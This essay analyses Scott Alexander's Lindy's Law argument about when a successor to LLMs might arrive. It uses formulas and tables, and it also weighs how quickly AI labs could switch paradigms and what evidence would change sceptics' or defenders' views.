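The blogger Scott Alexander argues that the sceptics' conclusion wouldn't follow even if they were right about LLMs. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he addresses people who think AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. His estimate uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. If a method has led for $a$ years, then

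$$P(\text{no successor within } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The formula follows if we are observing the method at a random moment in its time as leader, so that the fraction of that time already past is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The chance of a successor reaches 25% when $a/(a+t)$ falls to 0.75, which happens at $t = a/3$. For the transformer, which is nine years old, this gives three years, as Alexander says. For modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives 5.3 years, which he rounds to five.

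| Counting from | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

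Alexander's arithmetic is correct, and he gives the medians of nine and sixteen years, but he leaves out the late end of the range. The same formula gives a 25% chance that no successor to the transformer appears for 27 years. The answer also depends heavily on which breakthrough one counts from. Alexander chose the transformer and deep learning because LeCun and Marcus object at about those points. That choice is fair, but his list of breakthroughs includes only those that led to LLMs.

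The formula would not have done very badly in the past. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a 21% chance that the next item on Alexander's list was at least 34 years away, as it turned out to be. But we can't tell from a single case whether the formula is well calibrated.

For the question of concentration, the weakest assumption is that only time matters, because a successor arrives when people look for it. Alexander says the number of AI researchers has grown so fast that Lindy's Law is probably too slow, and he calls it a useful upper bound. This holds only if the number of people looking for a successor has grown too. The formula can be applied to their effort instead of years. If that effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, there is a 25% chance of a successor within 1.1 years and a 50% chance within 2.7. If it has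 halved every three years and continues to fall at that rate, all future effort will total a seventh of the effort so far, and the chance that a successor ever arrives is 12.5%.

The first case is probably closer to the truth. The number of arXiv papers without an LLM keyword grew by 24% between 2022 and 2024, and investors have since put billions into alternatives. But most of those papers weren't attempts to replace LLMs, so nobody knows how fast work on alternatives is growing.

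Alexander's estimate is also for any breakthrough as important as the transformer, but that breakthrough might not be the one AGI needs. If only half of such breakthroughs would be enough, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 12.5%. He has still shown that AGI isn't necessarily decades away if LLMs can't achieve it, but not that the delay would be short.

### How quickly could labs switch?

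Alexander's second argument is that labs will change methods when they have to. While more compute still improves LLMs, labs won't risk pursuing a new paradigm. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while labs try the proposals they already have. Progress would then resume at the same rate. The transformer took five years to produce ChatGPT, but he thinks developers spent most of that time building up compute, which they now have.

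Some history supports him. Sutskever says that AlexNet used two graphics processors and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which is equivalent to about two of today's. Testing an idea may therefore take little compute. Reasoning models also spread fast, and at least four other developers followed OpenAI within about a year.

But if frontier labs don't pursue the proposals, somebody else must first develop them far enough for a lab to judge which ones deserve a large trial. Patel raised this problem with Sutskever, saying that people adopted the transformer gradually, as it was shown to work at higher and higher levels of compute, and Sutskever agreed. Suppose a lab first tests a method on 100 chips, then uses ten times as many at each step, with each step taking four months. It would reach 100,000 chips after a year if nothing went wrong. With ten proposals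 to choose from, it would have to run the early steps for all of them.

The switch takes longer when the new method can't use what the lab already has.

| Kind of change | Can it use existing chips? | Can it use existing models? | Plausible time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training for an LLM, such as reasoning | yes | yes | under a year |
| New network that runs well on GPUs | yes | mostly no | one to three years |
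| Method that needs a new kind of chip | no | no | four years or more |

The times in the last column are rough guesses from past cases. Sara Hooker reports that developing a new chip takes two to three years, and a lab would then have to buy many of the chips and write the software. According to AAAI's report, AI research is becoming more tied to dedicated hardware, notably GPUs, which makes the last kind of change harder. A lab that has hired for one method for a decade also takes longer to switch, because few of its people know how to debug another. These obstacles also affect which proposals labs try. A lab in a hurry would probably choose the idea that best fits its GPUs, whether or not it was the best one.

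Alexander also assumes that labs would keep their money and compute during the confusion, but a visible stall could make investors withdraw, as they did in earlier AI winters. The one recent change of method doesn't fit his picture well either. Developers adopted reasoning while ordinary LLMs were still improving, and progress afterwards was more than twice as fast. So labs sometimes explore before progress stalls, and progress with a new method may be faster or slower than before.

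His argument is fairly convincing for changes that resemble reasoning models. But "a few months" is much too optimistic for methods that need different hardware or years of development, which are also the methods researchers currently have the least incentive to pursue.

### What would change each side's mind?

Both sides would first have to agree on what counts as an LLM. Otherwise defenders can count any successful system that contains a transformer as an LLM, and sceptics can call every improvement a new paradigm. One workable definition is a system that gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict human writing, which includes today's reasoning models but excludes AlphaZero.

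Sutskever's complaint about generalisation would be much weaker if an LLM could learn an unfamiliar job from about as much experience as a person needs. A fair test would use jobs that developers hadn't trained the model for, including some where no program can check the answer. Evidence that training a model on programming contests made it noticeably better at judgement in unrelated work would also weaken his complaint. LeCun should become less confident if world-model companies spent several billion dollars and still couldn't beat LLMs at planning a robot's actions, where a world model ought to have its greatest advantage.

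Defenders should worry if returns fell while spending kept rising. A year in which Epoch's index rose at less than half its recent rate, while compute still grew fourfold, would be a clear warning. They should also reconsider if a rival improved faster with scale, even if it was still behind. Suppose a new method needs ten times as much compute as an LLM to reach the same result in a small test, but only three times as much in a test 100 times larger. If that trend held, the new method would overtake the LLM after roughly another 70-fold increase in scale.

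Alexander's claim about switching is the easiest to test, but only if LLM progress stalls. If no lab found a way to restore the earlier rate of progress within 18 months of the stall, he would have been wrong about how much the field could leave until later.
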